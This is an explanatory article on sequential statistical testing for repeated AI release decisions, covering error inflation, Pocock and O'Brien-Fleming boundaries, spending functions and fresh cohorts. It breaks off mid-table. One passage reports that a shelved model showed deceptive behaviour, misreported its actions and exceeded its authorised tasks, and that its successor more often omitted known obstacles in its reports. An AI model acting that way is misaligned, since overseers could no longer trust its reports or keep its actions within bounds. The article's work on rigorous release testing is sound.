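# Sequential testing for repeated AI release decisions: dividing an error budget across looks, and why fresh cohorts do not prevent inflation

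## What is being tested when an AI system comes up for release again and again?

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for data that people examine more than once, when any examination may lead to the final decision. Its best-known use is in clinical trials. AI developers face the same problem when a new version fails its release test and they test it again, or repair it and test the repair, until something passes. An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a wrong release on one occasion but not over the whole series, so a developer who tests until something passes will release bad systems more often than the error rate of a single test suggests.

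The version up for release is the *candidate*, and the version already in use is the *incumbent*. A *look* is any occasion when the developer examines test results and could release the candidate, and a *cohort* is the set of tasks or users that supplies the data for a look. The developer has to freeze the candidate before testing, or the result will not describe any particular system. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a theoretical paper on certifying deployed AI systems, includes the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits in the frozen configuration. A certificate for one configuration does not automatically carry over to another, so even a new prompt makes a new candidate.

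### One release decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a candidate only if it fails on fewer than 5% of the tasks it will meet in use. Because nobody can observe that rate directly, the developer draws 400 tasks at random from the expected workload, runs the candidate once on each, and counts the failures. The tasks are independent, so failure on one does not change the chance of failure on another.

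The *null hypothesis* is that the candidate does not meet the standard, which here means that its true failure rate is 5% or more. The developer releases the candidate only if the test rejects this hypothesis, so the developer does not release it without enough data to show that it meets the standard. A *false release* is the release of a candidate that does not meet the standard. The *level* of the test is the largest probability of a false release that the developer will accept at this look, here 0.05.

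The cutoff follows from the binomial distribution. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of at most $k$ failures in 400 tasks is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{400}{i} p^i (1-p)^{400-i}.$$

This probability falls as $p$ rises, so among candidates that miss the standard, the one that fails exactly 5% of the time is the most likely to pass. It is therefore enough to control the error for that candidate. It produces 20 failures on average, and the probability is about 3.6% for 12 or fewer and about 6.1% for 13 or fewer. The test therefore passes a system with at most 12 failures. Its error rate is below the allowed 5% because failures come in whole numbers.

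deVadoss reaches the same rule from the other side, by computing an upper confidence bound on the failure rate and certifying only if the bound is no higher than the threshold. With 12 failures the 95% bound is about 4.8%, and with 13 it is about 5.1%.

A *p-value* expresses the same comparison as a single number. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines it as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the analysis were true. Here, more extreme means fewer failures. A candidate with 8 failures in 400 has a p-value of about 0.002 and passes. A candidate with 15 has a p-value of 0.15 and does not pass. Its failure rate of 3.75% is below the 5% standard, but a system that truly fails 5% of the time would do at least that well by luck in 15% of tests.

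*Power* is the probability that a candidate that meets the standard passes. It depends on how comfortably the candidate meets it:

| True failure rate | Average failures in 400 tasks | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 3.6% |
| 4% | 16 | 19% |
| 3% | 12 | 58% |
| 2% | 8 | 94% |

The candidate in the 4% row is good enough for release but fails the test four times out of five, which explains much of the temptation to test again. A failed look is weak evidence that a candidate is bad, so engineers who believe in their system are often right to want another try.

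More tasks give the test more power at the same significance level. A developer could also keep the error below 5% with only 59 tasks by allowing no failures, but a candidate with a 2% failure rate would then pass only 30% of the time.

The share of bad systems among those released depends on what the engineers submit, so it differs from the level, though the two are easy to confuse. If 90 of every 100 candidates have a 5% failure rate and the other 10 have a 2% failure rate, about a quarter of the releases will be bad, even though each bad candidate had only a 3.6% chance of being released.

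Some release gates reverse the burden of proof. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a framework for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools) after a change. Its null hypothesis is that the new version has not regressed from the old one. The significance level therefore limits false alarms, and a worse system gets through when the test misses a regression, which the paper's worked example allows with probability 0.10. If a team treated "no significant regression" as a pass, it would give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and a worse candidate would be more likely to pass a test with fewer runs.

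Bhardwaj guards against this with a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too few trials. Small tests are still appealing because large ones are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, and that checking a frontier model once on a suite of 50 scenarios could cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Three ways of testing again

If a candidate fails 14 of its 400 tasks, two more than allowed, the meaning of a second look depends on what the developer changes first.

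The developer may leave the candidate frozen and add tasks to the same dataset. With 400 more tasks, the ordinary cutoff for all 800 is 29 failures, so this candidate can fail at most 15 of the new ones and still pass. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 15% chance of doing that. If the candidate had failed 25 of the first 400 tasks, it could fail at most 4 of the new ones, and the same system's chance would be about 1 in 80,000. The two looks are correlated because the new total includes the old results. The same is true when clinical researchers check a trial as patients accumulate. In a two-group study that Patra and Jha simulated, 100 unadjusted looks raised the false-positive rate to 37.6%.

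Alternatively, the developer can keep the candidate frozen, set the old tasks aside and draw 400 new ones. The cutoff is again 12 failures. The system that fails 5% of the time has a 3.6% chance of passing this look, whether its first count was 14 or 25. The only effect of the first look is that the system has now had another attempt. As with the growing dataset, both looks test the same null hypothesis, because the system and the standard are unchanged.

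AI developers usually change the system between looks and test the changed version on a new cohort. Each look then tests a separate null hypothesis about that version. The change may have reduced the failure rate from 6% to 2%, or it may have fixed the failures the engineers saw and caused others they did not see. A false release then occurs when whichever version passes is a bad one.

deVadoss treats a deployment that the developer withdraws and resubmits several times as a family of certification tests. On that analysis, running a full-level test at every re-entry, which deVadoss calls the de facto practice, controls nothing across the family. The mathematics supports the point about control. The remark about practice is an assertion, since the paper's numerical studies are all synthetic and evaluate no real system.

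OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a public example of a developer holding a model back and continuing to work on it. The model was due for release in October 2026, but OpenAI shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, had misreported its actions in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the company planned to look for the cause of the regression while continuing to refine the underlying model.

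In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not say whether OpenAI trained the new model from the shelved one. According to OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the release), as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This compares the model with an earlier release, not with a fixed standard such as 5%. These accounts give no cutoffs or error rates. They illustrate an order of events but are not evidence that repeated testing let a bad model through.

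### Release at the first pass, or only if every look passes

A series of looks also needs a rule for combining the results into one decision. Under the *any-pass* rule, the developer releases the system at the first pass, so every further look adds another chance of releasing it in error. A frozen system that fails 5% of the time passes at least one of two disjoint cohorts with probability about 7%, although its probability of passing each one is no more than 3.6%. Under the *all-pass* rule, the developer fixes the number of looks in advance and releases the system only if it passes every one. The same system passes both cohorts with probability about 0.13%.

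When a candidate must pass every look to be released, the chance of a false release is never higher than the error at a single look. Each look can therefore use the full 0.05 level without dividing the error budget. This holds whether or not the looks are independent.

Requiring a pass at every look also rejects more good candidates. One that fails 2% of the time passes a single look with probability 94%, two looks with 88%, five with 73% and ten with 53%. Under the any-pass rule, its chance of passing rises to 99.6% after two looks. This is a good reason to allow retesting, and a second attempt is not in itself cheating. Naive any-pass testing is flawed because the developer gets the extra chance without a stricter cutoff to compensate for it.

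A developer could use the spare protection of the all-pass rule to loosen the cutoff when testing one frozen candidate on two disjoint cohorts. Allowing up to 16 failures at each look gives the 5% system a 21% chance of passing each look and about a 4.6% chance of passing both, which is still under the limit. The looser cutoff is unsafe if the engineers change the system between looks, because a good first version could pass the first look, and a bad revision would then need to pass only the second, with a 21% chance of doing so.

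Real release procedures can easily mix the two rules. A developer may require a candidate to pass every evaluation in a battery, which is an all-pass rule, and then repeat the whole battery until some version passes, which is an any-pass rule. Requiring every pass lowers the error in each round, but the error still builds up over rounds. A requirement of two passes in a row can also work as either rule. It is an all-pass rule if there are exactly two looks, but if the developer may keep drawing cohorts until two consecutive passes turn up, a bad system's chance of release still grows with each cohort, though more slowly than if one pass were enough.

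### What preregistration means here

Patra and Jha define preregistration as publicly recording the study plan before collecting data. Besides describing each test, the plan for a series of release tests must state the maximum number of looks, the rule for release, and how the permitted error is divided among the looks. Instead of publishing the plan, the developer could give a dated copy to an outside auditor. This would serve the same statistical purpose, as long as nobody can alter the plan once results come in.

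A developer needs a plan because an error rate describes a procedure over many imagined repetitions, including the looks the developer *would have taken* had the results been different. Suppose two developers' candidates each pass at the first look with 11 failures. The first developer would have stopped after a fail, while the second would have drawn new cohorts until a pass. Their data are identical, but the second developer's procedure had a higher chance of a false release. Without a record made beforehand, an outsider cannot tell which procedure produced the pass, and the developer may not know either.

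Some evidence from psychology suggests that committing to a plan changes what researchers report. Patra and Jha cite a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of ordinary articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the plan, before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, so it does not reliably measure how much bias the format removes.

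A developer could preregister a plan to test ten cohorts at a level of 0.05 each and release at the first pass, and the total error would still grow as much as it would without preregistration. But anyone reading the plan could calculate that error before the first task ran and ask for a stricter cutoff.

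## How much does repeated checking of growing data raise the error, and how do group-sequential tests prevent it?

When a developer keeps the candidate frozen and adds tasks to the same dataset, each look includes all the data from earlier looks. Medical statisticians worked out how to correct for such repeated looks decades ago, because clinical trials gather patients slowly and doctors want to know early whether a treatment works. Their *group-sequential test* examines the data after each batch of patients (or tasks) and uses cutoffs strict enough to keep the total error within a limit fixed beforehand.

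### Why one cutoff is not enough

Statisticians usually express the result of a look as a standardised score. If the standard is a 5% failure rate and the candidate has failed $X_j$ of its first $n_j$ tasks, the score is

$$Z_j = \frac{0.05\,n_j - X_j}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times n_j}}.$$

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's failure count falls below the count expected from a system that fails exactly 5% of the time. For that borderline system, the score roughly follows a standard normal distribution at each look, so it exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. In the 400-task test, a candidate passes with 12 failures (a score of 1.84) but not with 13 (1.61).

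At the next look the developer recomputes the score from all the tasks so far. The new score is a weighted mixture of the old one and the score on the new tasks alone:

$$Z_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{n_1}{n_2}}\;Z_1 + \sqrt{1-\tfrac{n_1}{n_2}}\;Z_{\text{new}}.$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_{\text{new}}$ are independent, so the correlation between the two looks is $\sqrt{n_1/n_2}$, which is 0.71 when the data double and 0.89 between the fourth and fifth of five equally spaced looks. This is why a system with 14 failures in the first 400 tasks had a far better chance of passing at 800 than one with 25. On average, each further look at growing data gives a bad system a smaller extra chance of passing than an entirely new test would.

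The borderline system in the earlier example has a 3.6% chance of passing at 400 tasks and a 3.9% chance at 800. Its chance of passing at least one of the two looks is 6.2%. With two disjoint cohorts of 400, that chance was about 7%.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how this error builds up over many looks in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). They considered a two-sided test, which rejects the null hypothesis if the score is far enough from zero in either direction. For normally distributed data, equally spaced looks and a 5% test at every look, the chance of at least one false rejection is:

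| Looks | Overall error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would have an overall error of 23%, so the correlation removes much of the inflation but not all of it. In a release test, only errors in the candidate's favour count, and these are about half of those in the table. At five looks, a developer who meant to accept a 2.5% chance of a false release would face a chance of about 7%.

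The error keeps growing because new data eventually outweigh the old. If the dataset grows a hundredfold between two looks, the old score has a weight of only 0.1 in the new one. Whatever the old score was, a borderline system then has at least a 4.9% chance of crossing 1.96 in either direction. Each further hundredfold increase brings another chance of at least 4.9%, so the probability of never crossing shrinks towards zero, and a false rejection is certain in the long run. It can take a very long time because each step needs a hundred times as much data as the last, which is also why going from 100 looks to 1,000 adds only 16 percentage points to the error.

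With pass/fail data, the error grows more slowly at first, because early counts are too small to reach significance and whole-number cutoffs are stricter than their stated level. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated running a 5% test after every pass/fail observation and found an overall error of about 23% by 100 observations and 26% by 150.

McPherson brought the result to doctors in 1974 with a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note's success as a teaching piece to two simple tables, one showing how repeated looks inflate the error and the other showing how to correct for it. With ten looks, a trial has to use a threshold of 1.07% at each look to keep the overall error at 5%.

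### Pocock's boundary and O'Brien and Fleming's

A group-sequential test replaces the single cutoff with a *boundary*, a list of cutoffs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for the $K$ planned looks. For a release test, the boundary has to satisfy

$$P(Z_1 \ge c_1 \text{ or } Z_2 \ge c_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } Z_K \ge c_K) = \alpha$$

for a system that only just misses the standard, where $\alpha$ is the total error budget.

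A program computes this probability one look at a time. It starts with the normal distribution of the first score and removes the part above $c_1$, which is the error at the first look. It then combines what is left with the distribution of the new data and removes the part above $c_2$, and so on for each later look. The total error is the sum of the removed parts. If it is above $\alpha$, the program raises the boundary and starts again.

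Many boundaries satisfy the equation, and they divide the error among the looks differently. In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same cutoff at every look. For five looks and a two-sided error of 5%, his cutoff is 2.413, or a p-value of about 0.0158 at each look. According to *Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs for Normally Distributed Outcome Variables* (2017), his work also made the method practical, because earlier designs had required an analysis after every patient.

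O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that falls with each look, with $c_j = c\sqrt{K/j}$. For five looks, $c$ is 2.040, so the cutoffs are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. In raw counts, the candidate must have fewer failures than the borderline system by the same margin at every look, which is hard to achieve in the first batch alone.

The table applies both boundaries to a candidate whose failure rate must be below 5%, with a look after every 160 tasks up to 800. The failure counts come from the normal approximation. Because a release test uses only one side of each boundary, the chance of a false release is 2.5%.

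| Tasks so far | Pocock cutoff | Failures allowed | O'Brien–Fleming cutoff | Two-sided p-value | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2.413 | 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | cannot pass |
| 320 | 2.413 | 6 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 3 |
| 480 | 2.413 | 12 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 11 |
| 640 | 2.413 | 18 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 19 |
| 800 | 2.413 | 25 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 27 |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary allows 27 failures at the last look, the same number as a single test after all 800 tasks, so its four early looks don't make the final one stricter. Pocock's boundary makes an early release easier, but a candidate with 26 failures in 800 tasks fails at the last look even though it would have passed a single test. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, notes that many people find this confusing.

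Developers who accept a 5% chance of a false release can use lower boundaries. For five looks, Pocock's cutoff then falls to 2.122.

### How the correlation makes room for 0.0158

The simplest way to keep five looks within a 5% budget is to test each at 1%. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so this works however the looks depend on one another. But the sum can count the same mistaken release twice, as when a bad system crosses the cutoff at both the third and fourth looks, though the developer would have released it only once.

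With two looks, Pocock's level is 0.0294 at each. These add up to 0.0588, but the overall error is only 0.05 because, when there is no true effect, the score is beyond the cutoff at both looks in 0.0088 of trials. If the looks were independent, this would happen less than a tenth as often. With five looks, the level is 0.0158 at each. These add up to 0.079, but the overall error is again 0.05 because some trials cross the cutoff at more than one look. Five independent looks would allow a level of only 0.0102 each, barely above the 0.01 from an equal split.

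AI researchers sometimes confuse these methods. An appendix to *Suitability Filter* (2025), a paper on checking classifiers after deployment, gives Pocock's level as the total divided by the number of looks, which is actually the equal split and is safe but needlessly strict. Its formula for O'Brien and Fleming's method is a more serious mistake. It allows the full 5% at the last look, so any chance of a false rejection at an earlier look pushes the total over the limit.

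### When a look comes early

Both boundaries assume that the developer fixed the number and spacing of the looks in advance, but real schedules slip. In 1983 Lan and DeMets suggested fixing the rate at which the test uses up its error budget instead of fixing the cutoffs.

Their method measures progress by the *information fraction* $t$, the share of the planned information collected so far. For a failure rate on independent tasks, this is the number of tasks so far divided by the planned maximum. In survival trials it is usually the share of the expected deaths or relapses, because patients who are still well add little information. A *spending function* $\alpha(t)$ gives the total error the test may have used by that point. It rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to $\alpha$ at $t = 1$.

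The two usual functions, for errors in one direction, are

$$\alpha_{\text{P}}(t) = \alpha \ln\bigl(1 + (e-1)t\bigr), \qquad \alpha_{\text{OF}}(t) = 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. With equally sized batches, the functions produce boundaries close to Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's, respectively.

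Suppose a developer has an error budget of 0.025 for false releases and plans looks after 400 and 800 tasks, using the Pocock-type function. At 400 tasks, $t$ is 0.5, and the function allots $0.025 \ln(1.859) = 0.0155$ to the first look, which gives a cutoff of 2.157. The second look gets the remaining 0.0095, and its cutoff is 2.201.

Now suppose the computing cluster has to close for maintenance, and the first look has to happen after 240 tasks. The information fraction is only 0.3, so the test may spend $0.025 \ln(1.515) = 0.0104$, and the cutoff rises to 2.312. This leaves 0.0146 for the final look. The correlation between the looks is now $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55, and the final cutoff has to satisfy

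$$P(Z_1 < 2.312 \text{ and } Z_2 \ge c_2) = 0.0146.$$

The solution is a cutoff of about 2.124. A single test with that cutoff would have an error of 0.0168, which is more than the 0.0146 left in the budget. The total error still stays within the budget because some of the bad systems that would cross at the end have already crossed at the first look. Keeping the original cutoffs of 2.157 and 2.201 would have pushed the total slightly over 0.025.

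The O'Brien–Fleming-type function would have let the developer spend only about 0.00004 at the early look, making an early release almost impossible and leaving nearly the whole budget for the end.

Looking later than planned raises the permitted error level at that look and lowers it at the next. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter with worked computer examples, describes a three-look study in which researchers take their first look at 76 participants instead of the planned 66. The permitted two-sided level changes from 0.0226 to 0.0253 at the first look and from 0.0217 to 0.0204 at the second.

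Spending functions are harder to compute accurately when looks are very frequent, because each look requires a numerical integration and small errors build up. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) point out in *Confidence Horizons* that a popular software package allows at most 30 looks for the family of boundaries that includes Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's. They derive continuous versions of these two boundaries, which let an analyst check after every observation between a chosen first and last look. In their comparison, the continuous versions stopped sooner on average, but the group-sequential tests were more likely to detect a real effect by the end. An AI developer who gets results in large batches has little reason to give up that power.

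### What the early looks cost

With stricter cutoffs, a good candidate needs more data to have the same chance of passing. Skovlund reports that Pocock's boundary raises the maximum number of patients by 10% for two looks, 15% for three, 18% for four and 20% for five. In her simulations, a five-look trial planned for 80% power had only 72% without the extra patients. The loss of power under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary was negligible. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) also found that O'Brien and Fleming's design needed markedly less extra data than Pocock's, with most of the increase coming between two looks and four.

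The maximum matters less if most tests stop before they reach it. *Sequential Analysis* compares designs for a study of two groups, each with 90% power to detect the same difference:

| Design | Maximum participants | Average if the difference is real |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 170 | 170 |
| Two looks, Pocock-type | 189 | 132 |
| Two looks, O'Brien–Fleming-type | 171 | 149 |

If there is no difference, the Pocock-type design uses 186 participants on average, more than a study with one look. An early-release boundary therefore saves an AI developer money on strong candidates but costs more on weak ones. The developer can reduce that extra expense by abandoning a candidate that has little hope of passing, which is called stopping for *futility*. Stopping for futility never causes a false release, but it does reject some good candidates that would have recovered. Some designs use the planned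 futility stops to justify a lower release boundary, and a developer who uses such a design has to follow them.

Skovlund also applied both boundaries to a finished trial of tamoxifen in 350 breast cancer patients, as if the researchers had planned three looks. At four years the p-value was 0.0114, below Pocock's limit of 0.022, so the trial would have stopped with 266 patients enrolled. O'Brien and Fleming's limit was 0.0006, so under their method the trial would have continued to seven years, when the p-value was 0.0001. The actual trial ran for ten years. Skovlund considers O'Brien and Fleming's method generally better for survival data because treatments that look good in the first months can turn out worse later.

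AI release tests seldom have to wait years for an outcome, but stopping them early still tends to make the measured failure rate too low, because a test is most likely to stop early when the candidate has been lucky. The release decision can be sound even when the published failure rate is too low.

### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes that the timing of the looks does not depend on the results. *Sequential Analysis* warns that a spending function no longer guarantees the error rate if the data influence the decision to look. For example, a developer might check again at 440 tasks after just missing the cutoff at 400, but wait until 800 after a poor result. A bad system then gets the extra look only when it is already close to passing. The developer can avoid this by fixing the schedule beforehand or leaving any changes to someone who has not seen the scores.

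Going past the planned maximum sample does more obvious damage, because the test has already used its whole error budget. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* reports simulations of group-sequential tests designed to have a 5% error rate. When an experiment collected much more data than planned, the error rose to 7% or 8%. When it collected too little, the error fell to between 1% and 3%, because the test never reached the later looks, which held most of its budget. A developer with a promising candidate can easily overshoot by adding a few more tasks after the last planned look. *Sequential Analysis* shows how to adjust the final cutoff for a sample that overshot its target, but the adjustment has to come before the final test.

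In the same simulations, group-sequential tests had more power than an equal split. With 14 looks and the planned amount of data, they detected a moderate effect 90% or 93% of the time, depending on the spending function, compared with 75% for the equal split. With 56 looks, the equal split fell to 62%, while the group-sequential tests hardly changed. Not all of this gain comes from the correlation between looks, because Spotify's spending functions also saved most of the error for the end, when the data were most informative, while the equal split gave every look the same share.

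The normal approximation can also be inaccurate when counts are small. At 320 tasks it allows three failures under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, but the exact binomial calculation allows four. Here the approximation is too strict, which reduces power but not safety. With other standards or dependent tasks, it could be too lenient. For example, 100 questions about the same ten documents provide less information than 100 separate tasks, and the true spread of the scores is wider than the formula assumes.

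For AI developers, the most restrictive condition is that the candidate cannot change during the test. If engineers repair it after 400 tasks and then run 400 more, the combined score mixes results from two systems, and a strong first version could allow a bad repair to pass. Group-sequential boundaries control the error from repeated looks at a single candidate, but they do not justify counting an old version's results toward a new one.

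### Asking for the result more than once

*Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) presents a method that works even if the developer does not know how the looks are correlated. The developer plans $d$ looks and releases the candidate only after $r$ of them have given a significant result, each at level $\alpha r/d$. With ten looks, a 5% budget and two required significant results, each look is tested at the 1% level instead of the 0.5% that an equal split would allow.

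For a bad candidate, the expected number of false passes is at most $d \times \alpha r/d = \alpha r$. Because the number of passes is never negative, the chance that it reaches $r$ is at most its expected value divided by $r$, which is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds regardless of how the looks depend on one another.

That generality makes the requirement harder to meet. For ten looks at growing data, McPherson's threshold was looser, at 1.07%, and only one pass was required. A developer who can trust the correlation formula should use it. Repeated significance is more useful when the formula is doubtful, or when looks are so frequent that a second or third pass takes little extra time. If the developer requires passes at 5% of the planned looks, the level stays at 0.25% whether there are 20 looks or 20,000.

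The developer has to count the required passes against all the planned looks, not just those so far. An open-ended test needs different thresholds. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024), by the same three researchers, shows that if the method requires passes at a fixed share of the looks so far, it cannot keep the threshold constant forever. The error shares would shrink like $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots$, whose sum grows without limit. The thresholds therefore have to tighten eventually, though this can happen very slowly.

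Like the looser cutoff for passing two disjoint cohorts, this method is safe only if the candidate stays frozen between looks.

### Group-sequential stopping on AI benchmarks

Recent work on AI evaluation uses these tests mainly to save computing time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock-type stopping to recorded results from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which compares models that answer questions about images. The data covered 206 models and about 14,400 test examples. The procedure started with 600 examples, added 100 at a time, and checked after each batch whether it could stop.

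For a single model, the saving depended on the precision the user wanted. A margin of 2.5 points either way required about a fifth of the examples, and a margin of 1.5 points required about half. Going from 8,000 examples to the full set narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7, because the benchmark weights all its datasets equally and the small ones contribute most of the uncertainty.

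The researchers also compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually stopped early enough to skip at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically ran to the end of the benchmark without reaching significance.

One experiment closely resembles a release decision. It compared two models from the top 15, treating one as the incumbent, and stopped testing once the other was at least 2 points better with 95% confidence, or once such an improvement looked unlikely. Across 100 such pairs, the procedure used 63% of the examples on average, a saving of 37%. The headline saving of 80% came from estimating a single model's score, so 37% is more realistic for a developer choosing between similar versions.

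Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The comparison favours their method because it could continue through the whole benchmark when a pair was close. The result shows the danger of guessing at a small sample size, but not that sequential testing uses each example more efficiently. They say their fixed-sample test was more powerful for a given amount of data.

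The experiments measure savings and how often the test could tell models apart, but not how often it declared a winner between two equally good models. The error control therefore depends on the mathematical assumptions, including independent examples and a number of looks fixed in advance. The experiments also did not correct for testing many pairs, so a developer who restarted the procedure for every new version would still face a growing chance of a false release.

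## Does a fresh, non-overlapping cohort at each look remove the inflation?

A fresh cohort at each look does not remove the inflation, because it doesn't reduce the number of chances to pass. The error from those chances builds up faster with disjoint cohorts than with data that accumulates across looks. A fresh cohort does prevent a candidate from passing merely because engineers fitted it to the old test tasks.

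### How the error builds up

Take a candidate exactly on the boundary of the standard, which passes each look with probability $\alpha$ and fails it with probability $1-\alpha$. Disjoint cohorts share no tasks, so the results are independent, and the candidate fails all $K$ looks with probability $(1-\alpha)^K$. A developer who releases at the first pass avoids a false release only if the candidate fails every time. Therefore

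$$P(\text{false release within } K \text{ looks}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

This is the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false release in the series. With a 5% test at each look, it grows as follows:

| Looks on disjoint cohorts | Chance of a false release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

With a fresh cohort at each look, a false release is more likely than not by the fourteenth look. For data that accumulate across looks, Armitage and colleagues found that the chance of at least one false positive was 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred.

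Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, simulated a researcher who compares two identical groups, starting with two measurements per group and testing again after each new pair. If the researcher gives up at 25 measurements per group, which allows 24 tests, the chance of a false positive is more than 25%. With 24 independent tests, it would be 71%.

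The difference comes from the same overlap between errors that allows Pocock's looser level. If the developer ran all five looks regardless of the results, a borderline candidate would have 0.25 false passes on average, with or without overlapping data. Those passes fall within 14% of series when the data grow, about 1.8 in each, but are spread over 22.6% of series when the cohorts are disjoint, about 1.1 in each.

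*Data Gluttony* (2025) describes the same effect in a simulation of seven treatments. In one design the tests were strongly correlated, while in the other each treatment had its own control group, which made the tests independent. The error rate per test was almost identical, at 5.10% and 5.12%, but the correlated design was less likely to produce at least one error.

The formula applies to candidates on the boundary, and retesting helps clearly worse ones much less. In the 400-task test with a cutoff of 12 failures, a system that fails 5% of the time has about a 30% chance of passing at least one of ten cohorts. This is lower than 40% because the test's actual error rate is 3.6%. For a system that fails 6% of the time, the chance is only about 4%. deVadoss had to add a boundary case to his simulation of repeated certification because systems with an 8% failure rate almost never passed and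 so showed no inflation. Naive retesting mostly lets through systems that narrowly miss the standard, and developers are most likely to keep testing these systems because a near miss looks like bad luck.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated 100 such near misses, each worse than the incumbent by slightly more than the standard allowed. When they tested every candidate at the full 5% level and released any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. They present the result as a warning about searching through one set of certification data, but the simulation drew each candidate's results independently, so it applies equally to fresh cohorts. The formula gives 97.5% if each candidate passes 3.6% of the time.

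*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) shows that when AI agents that analyse data are repeatedly updated, the risk of approving a bad version accumulates even if every update is tested on newly simulated data. A stricter test at every look slows this accumulation but does not stop it. With a 0.5% error rate at each check, 100 borderline updates would still have a 39% chance of producing at least one false approval.

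### What a fresh cohort does cure

Suppose a candidate fails 6% of tasks in use and failed 24 of the first 400 test tasks. The engineers write a special fix for each failure and change nothing else. On the old cohort, the new version has no failures and is certain to pass. On a fresh cohort, its chance of passing is 0.4%, the same as before the fixes. A fresh cohort therefore removes nearly all the benefit of fitting the system to the test.

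Reusing test cases can hide any error rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions* describes a version that copies a reliable method on every stored test case and makes a false discovery on all other data. It passes on the stored cases whenever the reliable method would, but its error rate in use is 100%, which a single fresh cohort would reveal.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate this problem from two others that new data leave in place. They study systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a benchmark. They name three sources of false promotion, their term for false release:

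- *Within-round selection*: the developer tests several candidates at once and picks the best, which favours candidates that had good luck.
- *Repeated testing*: more rounds bring more chances for a test to make an error.
- *Adaptive dependence*: earlier results on the evaluation set shape later candidates, which then face the same set again.

Using fresh data at each look removes only adaptive dependence, which comes from reusing the same data. According to the REUSE paper, selection and repeated testing would cause false promotions even then. The REUSE method addresses all three problems for developers who have to keep one evaluation set.

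Selecting among versions can greatly inflate the error rate within a single round. If a developer tests eight borderline versions on eight fresh cohorts at the 5% level, there is a 34% chance that at least one passes. If all eight versions run on the same fresh cohort, their results are usually correlated and the chance is lower, but it is still above 5% unless they always pass and fail together. The best result also tends to understate that version's failure rate. Among eight systems that each fail 5% of the time, the best typically has about 14 failures in 400, or 3.5%.

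Developers can also get extra chances to pass without new tasks or new versions. A language model may answer the same question differently each time because its output is partly random. A developer who reruns a candidate until it passes has tested it repeatedly, even if only the last run appears in the record.

### A pass after three failures

The familywise error rate is calculated for a series of looks before it begins. Once a candidate has passed, the developer also wants to know how likely it is to be good, which depends on how many times it failed before passing.

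Suppose half of all candidates are good. A good candidate passes a look with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.05. The developer keeps each candidate frozen, uses a fresh cohort at every look and stops at the first pass. Out of 10,000 candidates, about this many pass at each look:

| Look | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
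| 1 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
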